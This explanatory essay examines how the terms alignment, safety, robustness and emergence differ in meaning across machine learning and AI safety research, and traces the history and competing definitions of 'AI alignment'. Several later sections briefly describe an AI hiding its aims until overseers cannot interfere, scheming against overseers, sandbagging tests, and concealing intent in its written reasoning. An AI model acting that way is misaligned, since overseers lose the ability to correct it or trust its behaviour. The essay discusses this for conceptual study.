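# Alignment, safety, robustness and emergence: four words that mean different things in machine learning and AI safety

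## How one word comes to carry several meanings

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve at a task by adjusting to data instead of following rules written by a person. Researchers with quite different aims now share its vocabulary, including the words alignment, safety, robustness and emergence. Someone who builds translation software, someone who filters hate speech and someone who fears that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe may use the same one of these words to mean different things. Critics say that, as a result, people appear to agree when they do not, authors fail to cite relevant work, and reviewers judge papers by standards the papers were not meant to meet.

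A *model* is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph of a mushroom, and returns an output, such as the label "poisonous". *Training* means changing the parameters, usually in many small steps, until the outputs on a collection of examples (the training set) come close to the right answers. Because a model can do well on those examples partly by memorising them, researchers report its score on a *test set*, which is a set of examples held back from training. A good test score supports the conclusion that the model will do about as well on new data of the same sort, but not that it is good enough for a particular purpose. Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, remarked that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, while a person deciding whether to eat a mushroom would want 99% or more.

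A *large language model*, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers then train it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, a step called *fine-tuning*. In *learning from human feedback*, people compare several of the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and developers adjust the model towards answers like those. They often do this by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Human feedback is useful because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025).

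### Two communities and four words

Mainstream machine learning centers on a few large conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for the whole field, ACL for language and CVPR for images. Most of the work aims to improve performance on well-defined tasks. Wagstaff reviewed 152 papers from ICML 2011 and found that 148 reported experiments but only one interpreted its results in terms of the field the data came from. The conferences have changed a great deal since then, but researchers still support their claims with scores on shared datasets.

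The AI safety community consists of the researchers, institutes, laboratory teams and forums that focus on severe risks from advanced AI. Some of its papers go to machine learning conferences, but much of the discussion happens elsewhere, for instance on the Alignment Forum. The forum's founders said they created it mainly because powerful AI systems with the wrong goals may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that helped to start the field, has long made a similar case.

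Dividing researchers into these two communities is a workable simplification, but the two overlap. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite an influential 2021 agenda for "ML safety", by researchers at UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, that belongs about equally to both. They also describe another community, organised around fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, which studies topics such as algorithmic bias and misinformation. People disagree about whether its research counts as "safety".

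| Word | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | In translation, the links between the words of a sentence and the words of its translation | The property of an AI system that is trying to do what its developer or user wants |
| Safety | Detecting or refusing hateful, sexual, dangerous or otherwise harmful text and images | Preventing very large-scale harm from AI, up to human extinction |
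| Robustness | Keeping performance under random or natural disturbance such as noise or blur, measured on average | Keeping performance under the worst input an attacker can choose within stated limits |
| Emergence | An ability absent in smaller models and present in larger ones | Broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task |

The columns do not correspond exactly to the communities. Mainstream machine learning uses both meanings of robustness, for example. Each word also has more than two meanings, and the table gives only the pairs that are easiest to confuse.

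### Ambiguous words and general words

A *homonym*, in the broad sense, is one word with two or more separate meanings. Linguists often reserve the term for unrelated meanings that share a form, like the bank of a river and the bank that lends money, and use *polysemy* for related meanings, like "chicken" the animal and "chicken" the meat. The two are hard to tell apart. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu, 2025) lists the usual criteria, which are speakers' intuitions, shared etymology, and whether the mind stores the meanings in one entry or several, and notes that they give conflicting results. The two meanings of "alignment" in the table are probably polysemous, since both involve bringing one thing into line with another.

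Psycholinguistic experiments reviewed by Liu suggest that unrelated meanings of a word, such as the financial and river meanings of "bank", tend to suppress each other in a listener's mind, while related senses tend to activate each other. If the same is true of technical vocabulary, which is a guess, related senses are more likely to cause confusion than unrelated meanings.

Some words cover several kinds of case without being ambiguous. "Aunt" applies to a mother's sister and to a father's sister, but it has one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a customer who orders filet mignon. He would complain if a restaurant served it raw, but not if a butcher did, yet the phrase means the same thing in both places. "Safety" may work like this. If it means preventing harm from AI, which is roughly the definition Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend,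 then filtering hate speech and averting extinction are both instances of it. A general word can still cause misunderstandings, as when the restaurant customer is served raw meat.

An ambiguous word need not confuse anyone. In "I want to see you duck", the grammar shows that "duck" is a verb, not the bird. A mathematician reading about "alignment" between a French sentence and an English one can likewise tell the meaning from the surrounding words. Showing that a word has several meanings is therefore weak evidence that it causes harm.

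A shared name causes harm when people assume that the things it names are the same, an error psychologists call the *jingle fallacy*. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, illustrate it with the questionnaire items "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything", which are both labelled "orderliness". A spontaneous person with a tidy desk would score quite differently on the two. The reverse error, the *jangle fallacy*, is to assume that two labels must name two things. "Grit" and "conscientiousness" may be two labels for the same thing, since researchers have measured both with the statement "I finish whatever I begin".

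The jingle fallacy was named more than 120 years ago, according to *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, but psychologists have studied it less than the jangle fallacy. *Beyond redundancy* offers a plausible reason: standard statistical tools are good at showing that two differently named scales measure the same thing, but there is no equally convenient way to detect one name being used for two things. In machine learning, a reader commits the jingle fallacy by taking a model's high score on a "robustness" benchmark of blurred photographs as evidence that it will withstand a deliberate attack. The inference might be correct, but the shared name gives no reason to think so.

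### How technical words pick up extra meanings

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018), a paper for a debate workshop at ICML, is the best-known account of the problem from inside machine learning. It describes four bad habits, one of which is misusing language. The others concern speculation, sloppy experiments and decorative mathematics. The paper identifies three ways that language gets misused.

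A word can gain a second meaning through a *suggestive definition*, in which a researcher coins a technical term with an appealing everyday meaning and so brings in connotations that no one has argued for. Lipton and Steinhardt mention "thought vectors", the "consciousness prior", and algorithms said to have "curiosity" or "fear". Once such a term is established, later authors risk misleading readers if they use it and confusing them if they replace it. The name "reading comprehension" can also overstate what a test measures. When other researchers examined one such test, built from news stories, they found that a single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions and that only 2% required several.

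In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized AI researchers for naming programs after the abilities they hoped the programs had, and called such names "wishful mnemonics". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extends his point to benchmarks, which researchers tend to name after the skill they hope to be testing.

*Overloading* gives a new meaning to a term that already has a precise technical one. In mathematics, deconvolution undoes a convolution, an operation that mixes each point of a signal with its neighbours, as a blur does. Deep-learning researchers began using the word for a different operation, which enlarges an array of numbers inside a network. In a new paper, "deconvolution" may now mean either.

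Covariate shift is a more instructive case, because the term lost a part of its definition that matters in practice. Covariate shift occurs when the distribution $p(x)$ of inputs $x$ changes between training and use while the labelling rule $p(y \mid x)$, which relates each input to its correct label $y$, stays the same. For example, a skin-cancer detector trained on young patients may be used on old ones, for whom a given image still indicates the same disease. Because the rule is fixed, a researcher can correct for the shift by giving more weight to the training examples that resemble the new inputs. If the rule has changed as well, that correction can fail badly. The 2015 paper that introduced batch normalization, a popular technique for stabilising training, used "covariate shift" for any change in the distribution of a model's inputs, without requiring the rule to stay the same. The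 paper became so influential that, when Lipton and Steinhardt wrote, Google Scholar listed it first in searches for "covariate shift".

Overloading a term can also make an unsolved problem look solved. A generative model used to mean a model of the input distribution $p(x)$, or of the joint distribution $p(x,y)$ of inputs and labels. With $p(x)$, one can in principle infer one part of an input from another, such as the right half of a picture from the left. By 2018 authors were calling anything that produced realistic-looking data a generative model, including popular image generators that could not make such inferences.

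The last route produces *suitcase words*, a term that Lipton and Steinhardt take from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. Minsky used it for words such as "consciousness" and "emotion", which pack together mental processes that may have no common cause. Lipton and Steinhardt's main example from machine learning is "interpretability". It has no agreed meaning, so two papers that seem to discuss the same property may be about different ones. Another example is "generalization", which can mean doing well on held-back test data or on a different population. A reader who confuses the two will overrate current systems.

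They object to suitcase words only in technical arguments. In everyday speech, or as the name of an aspiration, such a word can point to something that unites its contents, and "artificial intelligence" is a good name for a university department. Their example of the problem is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding text of the AI safety community, which puts "intelligence" and "optimization power" into an equation as though each were a single number. By the same reasoning, "alignment" is harmless in the name of a research group but risky as the label on a graph's axis.

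A word's meaning can also broaden without anyone misusing it. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) describes how "reinforcement learning", once the name of a specific family of methods, came to cover almost any system that acts on its own towards a goal. The paper attributes this change to commercial excitement, which often stretches the terms used for a new technology.

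Lipton and Steinhardt hand-picked their examples, deliberately choosing from their own papers and from researchers they admire, and they counted nothing. They say they are speculating when they call the habits more common than before. Their examples show that the mechanisms exist, but are little evidence of how often they operate or how much harm they do. The pattern has at least persisted. *Rigor in AI* (2025) lists several incompatible uses of "hallucination", among them output that is factually wrong and output that does not appear in the input. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the original document is a hallucination only in the second sense.

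### What people say a word means and how they apply it

The meaning of a word can differ within one speaker as well as between speakers. The philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguishes the *manifest concept*, which is what people say and believe they mean by a word, from the *operative concept*, which governs how they apply it. Haslanger (2005), *What Are We Talking About?*, gives the example of the word "tardy" at her son's school. By the district's rule, a pupil who arrives after the 8:25 bell is tardy. One morning when they were running late, her son told her not to worry because nobody is ever tardy on Wednesdays. His teacher did not hand in the attendance sheet on Wednesdays until after the first period. The district's rule was the manifest concept, while the operative concept in that classroom depended on when the teacher handed in the sheet.

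Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply the distinction to AI safety. They think many researchers would accept a definition of the field as work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. In practice, the same people often treat research on algorithmic bias or misinformation as marginal, although it clearly fits that definition. Their evidence comes from published definitions, mission statements and introductory texts, and they say only that researchers would "probably" accept the definition. A more direct check would be to give the same people a definition and then have them sort a set of research projects.

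This limits what one can learn by comparing definitions. Two researchers might write the same definition of safety but disagree about which cases it covers, or disagree about the definition but classify every case the same way.

### What would count as evidence of harm

Haslanger asks whether disagreements in debates about race and gender are real or whether the parties are talking about different things. *False agreement* is the reverse case, in which two parties assent to the same sentence but mean different things by it. Showing that it has happened requires evidence that both assented and that their meanings diverge when the sentence is spelled out. For example, two members of a panel might endorse "developers should test models for safety before release". Their agreement is false if, when asked which tests would do, one lists hate speech and sexual content, the other lists help with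 biological weapons and attempts to escape human control, and each considers the other's list beside the point. If both say "all of those", they agreed on a general word, and the agreement is real. If each knew what the other meant and signed anyway, the vagueness was a compromise, of the kind diplomats use on purpose.

A *missed citation* is harder to attribute to a shared word. The uncited work has to be relevant, and the word has to be the reason it went uncited. Researchers overlook each other for many other reasons, such as attending different conferences, not knowing each other, or finding the other side's questions dull. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also note that the boundaries of a discipline already shape what its members are expected to read. A fair test would compare how often two groups cite each other on a topic where they use the same word in different senses with how often they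 do so on topics where they don't. If the rates are similar, the shared word is probably not the cause.

A shared word can also help, since someone who searches for "robustness" will at least come across both literatures. Wagstaff's example of a jargon barrier is a method with two names. "Cross-validation", a standard way of estimating test performance, is also called "rotation estimation" outside machine learning, and a person who knows one name may never find work under the other. When one word has several meanings, the problem is more likely to be a page of irrelevant results, as with covariate shift and batch normalization, and a reader who gives up before reaching the relevant ones.

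A review counts as *confused reviewing* only if its text shows that it judges a paper by another community's meaning of a word. A reviewer who complains that a paper on "alignment" never evaluates translation quality, when the paper is about whether a chatbot follows its user's intentions, would qualify. Many unfair reviews would not meet this definition. Wagstaff complained that reviewers at the main venues recognised little besides new algorithms and new theory as a contribution, and rejecting a safety paper on that ground reflects a preference about what counts as research. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that inexperienced reviewers let misused language pass, but the failing there is more in not asking what a word means than in applying the wrong meaning. A reviewer may also understand exactly what "catastrophic risk" means in a paper and think the topic a poor use of a conference slot.

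## Alignment as matching and alignment as doing what people want

Alignment is a relation between two things, so a claim that something is aligned is incomplete until we know what it should agree with. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) ask two questions in *Position*, an ICML paper about the phrase "AI alignment": what are we aligning, and with what? They ask about AI systems, but the same questions clarify the older uses of the word in translation and image search, where the answers are much less controversial.

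### Links between words

Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1993), a team at IBM, wanted computers to learn translation from the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, which exist in English and French. Researchers could already pair up the sentences of a text and its translation by comparing sentence lengths. In *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, the team went on to pair up the words.

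Brown and colleagues define an alignment as showing, for each French word, the English word from which it arose. In the most plausible alignment of "And the program has been implemented" with "Le programme a été mis en application", "programme" comes from "program", the last three French words all come from "implemented", and no French word comes from "And". Some French words have no English source, such as "à" in "J'applaudis à la décision" ("I applaud the decision"), and Brown and colleagues link those to an invisible empty word. They give every possible alignment some probability of being correct, even the one that traces all seven French words to "And", though that one is far less probable.

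A program needs to know how words translate to find the links, but it needs the links to learn how words translate. Koehn (2006), in *Machine translation (II)*, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. *Expectation-maximisation* solves it by starting from a guess and alternating between two steps. In the expectation step, the program uses its current translation probabilities to calculate how likely each link is. In the maximisation step, it counts the links, weighting each by its probability, and uses the counts to calculate better translation probabilities.

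The sentence pairs "la maison / the house" and "la fleur / the flower" are enough to show how the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm works. This example leaves out the empty word to keep the numbers simple, as the classroom exercise *Model 1 EM example* does. The probability that the English word $e$ produces the French word $f$ is $t(f \mid e)$. At the start all these probabilities are equal, so "maison" is as likely to come from "the" as from "house", and every link has probability 1/2.

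Now count the links. "The" occurs in both pairs. It collects 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for "la", 1/2 for "maison" and 1/2 for "fleur", which makes 2 in all. "House" occurs once and collects 1/2 for "la" and 1/2 for "maison", which makes 1. Dividing each count by its total gives

$$t(\text{la} \mid \text{the}) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad t(\text{maison} \mid \text{the}) = \tfrac{1}{4}, \quad t(\text{la} \mid \text{house}) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad t(\text{maison} \mid \text{house}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

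and the link between "maison" and "house" now has probability

$$\frac{t(\text{maison} \mid \text{house})}{t(\text{maison} \mid \text{house}) + t(\text{maison} \mid \text{the})} = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/4} = \frac{2}{3}$$

It rose because "the" also has to account for "fleur", which makes it a weaker explanation of "maison". The link between "la" and "the" is still at 1/2 after this round, since "the" and "house" are equally good at producing "la". A second round lifts it to 7/12 and lifts the "maison" link to 20/27, about 0.74, and further rounds push both towards 1. (With the empty word included, the first round takes the "maison" link from 1/3 to 1/2.)

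This is Model 1, the simplest of the five models that Brown and colleagues describe. It ignores word order, whereas the later models account for word positions and for how many French words each English word tends to produce. A ten-word English sentence and a ten-word French one allow $11^{10}$ alignments of this kind, about 26 billion, but Model 1 is simple enough that an algebraic shortcut can compute the counts in a number of steps that grows only with the sum of the two lengths.

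Alignment here means linking a French word to the English word it came from. A link can be mistaken, but its correctness doesn't depend on anyone's wishes or values. Brown and colleagues thought that such alignments were "inherent in any sufficiently large bilingual corpus" and that a program could find them.

### Closeness between vectors

Neural networks represent words, sentences and pictures as *vectors*, which are lists of numbers, and researchers carried the word "alignment" over into this setting. Early neural translators squeezed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length and wrote the translation from that. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck, and let the network look back over the source sentence before it wrote each new word. For each source word $i$ the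 network computes a score $e_i$, converts the scores into weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, and mixes the source vectors $h_i$ in those proportions:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

Suppose the network is about to write "house" and gives "la" a score of 0 and "maison" a score of 2. The weights are then 0.12 and 0.88, so "maison" supplies most of the mixture $c$. Bahdanau and colleagues call this a soft alignment because each source word gets a share of the weight instead of a yes or no. *A Character-Level Decoder without Explicit Segmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) treats the weight as the probability that a given target symbol goes with a given source symbol, which is close to what Model 1 computes.

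Nobody tells the network which links are correct, so it learns them only from how well it translates. When Bahdanau and colleagues inspected the links afterwards, they found that the links agreed with their intuition. Researchers now call this technique attention, and it became the core of the networks behind chatbots. These networks compute similar weights for every word they write, even when the chatbot ignores its user's wishes.

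*Multimodal learning*, in which a model handles more than one kind of data, such as pictures and text, uses the word "alignment" in two ways. The survey by Tadas Baltrušaitis and colleagues that set out the field's standard taxonomy lists alignment as one of five core challenges, along with representation, translation, fusion and co-learning. There it means finding the relations between parts of two kinds of data, for example between the steps of a recipe and the moments in a video when the cook performs them, much as word alignment matches the words of an English sentence to those of its French translation.

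The other use concerns whole pictures and whole captions. Developers train a model to turn both into vectors and to place each picture near its own caption. They do it with a *contrastive loss*, a loss being the number that training tries to lower. In a batch of $N$ pictures with their captions, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between picture $i$ and caption $j$. The loss for picture $i$ is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij})}$$

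and a matching term runs from captions to pictures. Say there are two pictures, and the first has similarity 2 with its own caption and 1 with the other. The fraction is then 0.73 and the loss 0.31. If training moves the similarities to 3 and 0, the fraction rises to 0.95 and the loss falls to 0.05. The formula pulls each picture towards its caption and pushes it away from the others.

A model could do well on this and still be poor at matching parts. It could pick "a brown dog chasing a white cat" out of a thousand captions about cars, beaches and birthday cakes just by detecting a dog and a cat, without identifying which one is brown. So the jingle fallacy is possible within multimodal learning, even when human values aren't involved.

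*Cross-lingual alignment* brings the word vectors of two languages into the same space. Suppose that in two dimensions English "cat" is at (1, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1), while German "Katze" is at (0, 1) and "Hund" at (−1, 0). Rotating the English vectors 90° anticlockwise moves each word onto its translation. If the same rotation also moves "horse" close to "Pferd", a pair not used to choose the rotation, the two vocabularies have a similar layout and the rotation can serve as a dictionary. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and researchers look for the rotation $W$ that minimises $\sum_i \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$ over a list of known translations $(x_i, y_i)$. The term can mislead because it would also be a reasonable name for training chatbots on human feedback in several languages, which developers now do.

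### Values, intentions and instructions

In AI safety, the word "alignment" began with the worry that a very capable machine might pursue the wrong goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote of "value alignment", by which he meant roughly that a machine's *utility function*, the score it tries to maximize, should agree with human values. In a 2014 research agenda on superintelligence, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". A second agenda, on systems built with machine learning, followed in 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, used "AI alignment" for all research on building advanced machines so that running them turns out well.

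Much of this history comes from a reply to a post on the discussion site LessWrong, under the heading *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*. The reply is evidently by Paul Christiano, who worked on learning from human feedback at OpenAI. Its writer recalls renaming his blog from "AI control" to "AI alignment" in 2017, and Christiano's blog has that name. Rob Bensinger and others at MIRI had suggested the change, offering "alignment" as a synonym for Nick Bostrom's "control problem", the problem of getting an AI to serve the people who built it.

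Jha and colleagues date the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016 and cite a post by Christiano from that year as one of its first uses. The post is probably a poor example, because its web address has "control" where its title has "alignment", which suggests that Christiano retitled it after he changed terms.

Christiano wanted a narrower definition than Yudkowsky's. By 2018 he was using "AI alignment" for building systems that try to do what their operators want them to do, and he later called this *intent alignment* to avoid confusion. The system only has to try, so an assistant who books you an aisle seat because she wrongly believes you prefer one is aligned with you in this sense. Philosophers would say that Christiano means "what their operators want" *de dicto*, so that the system aims at whatever the operators want but may be mistaken about what that is. On the *de re* reading, the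 system has to aim at the particular things they actually want, so the assistant who books the aisle seat fails.

Intent alignment and value alignment also differ. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by the AI safety researcher David Krueger, gives the example of a translation app, which people expect only to translate when they ask. An agent that acts without waiting for instructions would need to share its owner's values quite closely before the owner could safely give it control. The two kinds of alignment can also conflict. If a user asks for help with a threatening letter to an ex-wife, an intent-aligned system writes a good one, but a value-aligned system, on most accounts of human values, does not.

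According to Krueger, most AI researchers found talk of a machine's intentions rather silly until about 2020. GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, changed this. Its developers had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, and it did not follow instructions. Yet if someone typed "Strawberry -> Fraise", "Orange -> Orange" and "Apple ->", it would continue with "Pomme". It could translate the names of fruit into French but did not do so on request, so developers needed a way to make it do what it was asked.

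In 2022 OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human feedback. In the paper describing it, Long Ouyang and colleagues wrote that large language models produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and concluded that the models are "not aligned with their users". Raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, which is good evidence that some of the larger model's failures did not come from a lack of ability. But a model may give an untruthful answer because it does not know the right one. Under intent alignment that would be an honest mistake, whereas Ouyang and colleagues count it as misalignment because they assess the text and not what the model was trying to do.

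### Whether the word first meant avoiding extinction

The LessWrong post that Christiano was answering objects to the InstructGPT usage. It assesses OpenAI's plan for alignment research and was written soon after the launch of ChatGPT. It argues that a model which fails to follow simple instructions lacks capability, and that even toxic and biased answers are not misalignment. On this view, the one goal of alignment is that AI does not kill everyone. The author suspected OpenAI of widening the word to cover its ordinary product work, and called this "alignment-washing", by analogy with greenwashing.

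Christiano replied that "alignment" had never meant only preventing extinction. Russell's value alignment, MIRI's "beneficial goals", Bostrom's control problem and Christiano's own definition all cover much more. He blamed the AI safety community for using the term loosely and for hiding claims about what matters inside its definitions. He criticized Yudkowsky's definition most strongly. If alignment is whatever makes advanced AI turn out well, he argued, almost any research might count, including research that only makes systems more capable, and people who define the word that way cannot complain when others stretch it.

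Krueger's account lies somewhere between the two. He says that researchers invented the term for the hard technical problem within existential safety, the effort to prevent AI from destroying humanity. That problem was how to build an AI you could trust not to act against you. The existential safety community then also used the word for itself, for its aim of preventing extinction, and for any technical work towards that aim. After GPT-3, the word also came to mean getting language models to do what we want.

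The definitions support Christiano's view. An advanced AI that embezzled from its owner and harmed nobody else would be misaligned under every definition he lists, though extinction has nothing to do with it. But the early authors were nearly all writing about machines smarter than people, and Christiano grants that MIRI may have defined the term only for those. The post's author conceded that the word had never referred exclusively to extinction and made the weaker claim that on LessWrong it had *usually* been about extinction, which may well be true. If so, in Haslanger's terms, the manifest concept would be the broad one in the definitions, and the operative concept would be the narrower one that decided which posts people saw as on topic. The author called this claim an impression without rigorous evidence, and somebody could check it by sorting a sample of old posts. Christiano's own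 usage was also a little less consistent than he remembered, since in 2017 he had described alignment as building systems that robustly advance human interests.

The exchange did produce a usable test for the case they were arguing about. Christiano says that teaching a model to understand an instruction improves its capability, while training it to comply with an instruction it already understands is alignment. He adds that some people would call the first alignment as well, which is the *de re* reading again. By his test, GPT-3's French fruit is a matter of alignment, and teaching the model the French for a fruit it has never come across is a matter of capability. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a model that cannot do something may behave just like one that could but does not.

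### Three concepts under one name

*The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (Grietzer, 2024), which draws on notes by Tushita Jha, lists six problems that people in the field call "the alignment problem": preventing takeover by AI agents, making an AI's reasoning intelligible, making AI good at tasks as specified, protecting human agency, teaching an AI a human utility function, and securing good long-term outcomes for society. Anyone who treats one of the six as central is relying on a theory about how it relates to the others. For example, many mainstream researchers count progress on following instructions as alignment work, while people who worry about takeover dismiss it as capabilities research. Grietzer thinks the two sides should stop arguing about the word and argue about whether progress on following instructions helps prevent takeover.

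Jha and colleagues, whose paper grew out of the same notes, answer their two questions for each of three concepts.

*Task reliability* means that an AI does what we want it to do. In this sense, we align an AI's measurable behaviour on particular tasks with the developer's intentions. InstructGPT uses "alignment" this way. The definition is extremely broad, since a system is misaligned if its outputs are in any respect less competent than the best possible ones. For example, a chess program that loses a game it could have drawn is misaligned by this definition.

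Under *social judiciousness*, an AI system is misaligned if its outputs in the setting where people use it create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. Examples include a hiring tool that copies the prejudices in its training data and a persuasive chatbot used by a propagandist. Alignment here applies to the model together with the people and institutions around it, and the standard comes from outside the company.

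*Takeover avoidance* is the concept closest to MIRI's. In this sense, an AI system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. Aligning a future, very capable system means ensuring that the target it works towards does not lead it to seize control. On this view, a misaligned system of that kind would have a reason to hide its real aim until people could no longer interfere, so good behaviour during testing is weak evidence of alignment.

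The definitions of takeover avoidance and social judiciousness overlap more than their names suggest. The first doesn't mention takeover, so a feed that optimises for keeping teenagers awake at night is misaligned under both. Christiano's definition, intent alignment, has no clear place among the three. Like task reliability, it concerns the wishes of the developer or user, but it assesses what the system is trying to do, which is closer to takeover avoidance. This is awkward for the three-way division, because many researchers use his definition.

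### Whether one change can help one kind of alignment and harm another

Jha and colleagues also argue that the three concepts conflict, because a realistic change to a model can improve its alignment in one sense and worsen it in another. Some of their examples are better than others.

Recommender systems are the most convincing case. A system that gets its developer the clicks they want is reliable at its task, but if it does so by feeding addiction or polarisation, it fails on social judiciousness. How much recommenders polarise people is an empirical question, but the conflict doesn't depend on assumptions about future technology. Nor does it depend on terminology, because what a company wants can differ from what is good for everyone else.

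The case of hallucination is weaker. Reducing false statements helps society, since people repeat what chatbots tell them. Jha and colleagues say that someone worried about takeover might still object, because a model with a more accurate picture of the world may also know more about its own situation, and so be better at scheming against its overseers or deliberately underperforming on tests. Each step is plausible, but none is certain. A model that stops inventing court cases has not obviously learned anything about its overseers. The objection also applies to nearly every improvement in ability, and it matters only if the model already has bad aims. Jha and colleagues say only that such progress may be undesirable unless specific countermeasures come with it.

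Another case concerns the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. A developer may train a model so that its written reasoning contains nothing objectionable. The model then does better on a test that looks only at the text. But Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI researchers warned that such training can lead a model to hide its intent, which is what people concerned with takeover fear most. Unlike the case about hallucination, this one has experimental evidence.

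They also note that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models did better than their predecessors on some mathematical tests but hallucinated more than GPT-4.5. This shows that a model can be better in one desirable way and worse in another. Because the comparison is between different models rather than one model before and after a change, it does not establish that a single change caused both differences. Both properties are arguably matters of task reliability, since Jha and colleagues include reducing hallucination among their examples of that concept.

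The mathematics example comes from their distinction between *positive* alignment, having the properties we want, and *negative* alignment, lacking the ones we don't. They concede in a footnote that the two are logically equivalent. Let $W_a$ mean that we want the system to do $a$, and $D_a$ that it does $a$. They write positive alignment as $D_a \to W_a$ for every act $a$, and negative alignment as $\neg W_a \to \neg D_a$. In their view, the two differ in how they can be checked, because a developer can test a fixed list of wanted acts but can't list every unwanted one. That is true, but they concede too much by treating the two as logically equivalent. Both formulas say that everything the system does is wanted, while "it does what we want" is $W_a \to D_a$, a separate condition. A computer that is switched off satisfies both of their formulas but is useless. A system that does everything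 we want, and also many things we don't, satisfies only the third.

They infer from these conflicts that no single ideal of alignment can unify the three, and they compare the concepts to "red all over" and "green all over". This does not follow. A drug can lower a patient's blood pressure and damage her kidneys, and we don't conclude that there are two competing kinds of health. The ideals would exclude each other as the colours do only if no system could be at once reliable, good for society and free of any drive to take control. The examples show only that a change aimed at one ideal can set back another. That is still a reason for a developer with a limited budget to say which ideal a piece of work is for.

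Jha and colleagues accept that some work serves more than one ideal. For instance, filtering the training data may help with both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness, with little loss of task reliability, and they think evaluations by outsiders may be useful from several points of view. They also accept that their case is conceptual and that they have measured none of the trade-offs. They suggest future research on how often interventions that reduce hallucination also increase abilities relevant to scheming.

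### Whether the word is empty

In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) think the problem with "alignment" is worse than having several meanings. They borrow the term *empty signifier* from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau for a word with no fixed referent, which can unite different groups because each fills it with its own meaning. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values, but Kirk and colleagues list many things researchers say AI should align with: our standards, wants, motives, intents, expectations, goals or values, our preferences (revealed, stated or ideal), our norms of communication, and the avoidance of suffering or even extinction.

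A slogan like this is too abstract to guide data collection, because a company that trains a model on human feedback must give its raters definite instructions. Kirk and colleagues identify two decisions the company must make. The first is whether to ask about quality in general ("which summary is best?") or about named traits such as honesty and harmlessness. The second is whether to define the terms for the raters. In a *prescriptive* approach, the company sets one interpretation and treats disagreement among raters as error. In a *descriptive* approach, the raters use their own judgement, and their disagreement is part of what the researchers want to know.

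Two datasets for "alignment" can therefore contain different things. Google's researchers, for instance, gave raters a definition of safety based on the company's own principles, so their data record how well outputs match company policy. Researchers sometimes mix the approaches without noticing. Kirk and colleagues found one paper that calls the evaluation of a summary "both subjective and multidimensional" and on the same page discusses disagreement as noise that more labels might average out. All of this variation is within the InstructGPT usage, so two researchers who both work on human feedback may still mean different things by an aligned model.

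"Empty" seems to me too strong for most technical uses of "alignment", though it suits the slogans. Word alignment has an exact definition, and intent alignment excludes many problems, including honest mistakes. Several items on Kirk and colleagues' list, such as wants, intents and goals, are also near-synonyms. Their stronger claim, that the vagueness helps particular groups hold power, comes from political theory, and they do not test it.

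Some readers defend the broad use of "alignment". One commenter on Grietzer's essay compared it to "ethics", which covers both the theory of moral truth and the allocation of donated organs, yet "I study ethics" is still a useful description. Another commenter wanted to restrict the word to things that have goals, arguing that even an axe that cuts well is not aligned with the person swinging it. By that standard, an ordinary chatbot may be neither aligned nor misaligned, and most of the InstructGPT usage is a category mistake. But the rule would also exclude the alignment of sentences in translation, so it can only be a proposal about AI.

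### One sentence in nine readings

Suppose a paper's abstract contains the sentence "We improve the alignment of a vision-language model." A vision-language model takes in pictures and text together. The claim could refer to any of the following results.

| Reading | What agrees with what | A result that would support the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Matching parts | Phrases in a caption with regions of the picture | The model links "the red cup" to the right region more often |
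| Soft alignment | Attention weights with the relevant parts of the picture | More of the weight falls on the cup when the model writes "cup" |
| Shared vector space | Whole pictures with their captions | The model picks the right caption out of a thousand more often |
| Cross-lingual alignment | Captions in one language with their translations | A Hindi caption retrieves the same picture as the English one |
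| Task reliability | Outputs with the developer's intentions | Descriptions have fewer errors and keep to the requested length |
| Intent alignment | What the model tries to do with what its user wants | The model more often uses an ability it has when a user asks for it |
| Value alignment | The model's conduct with human values | It warns a forager, unasked, that the mushroom in the photo is poisonous |
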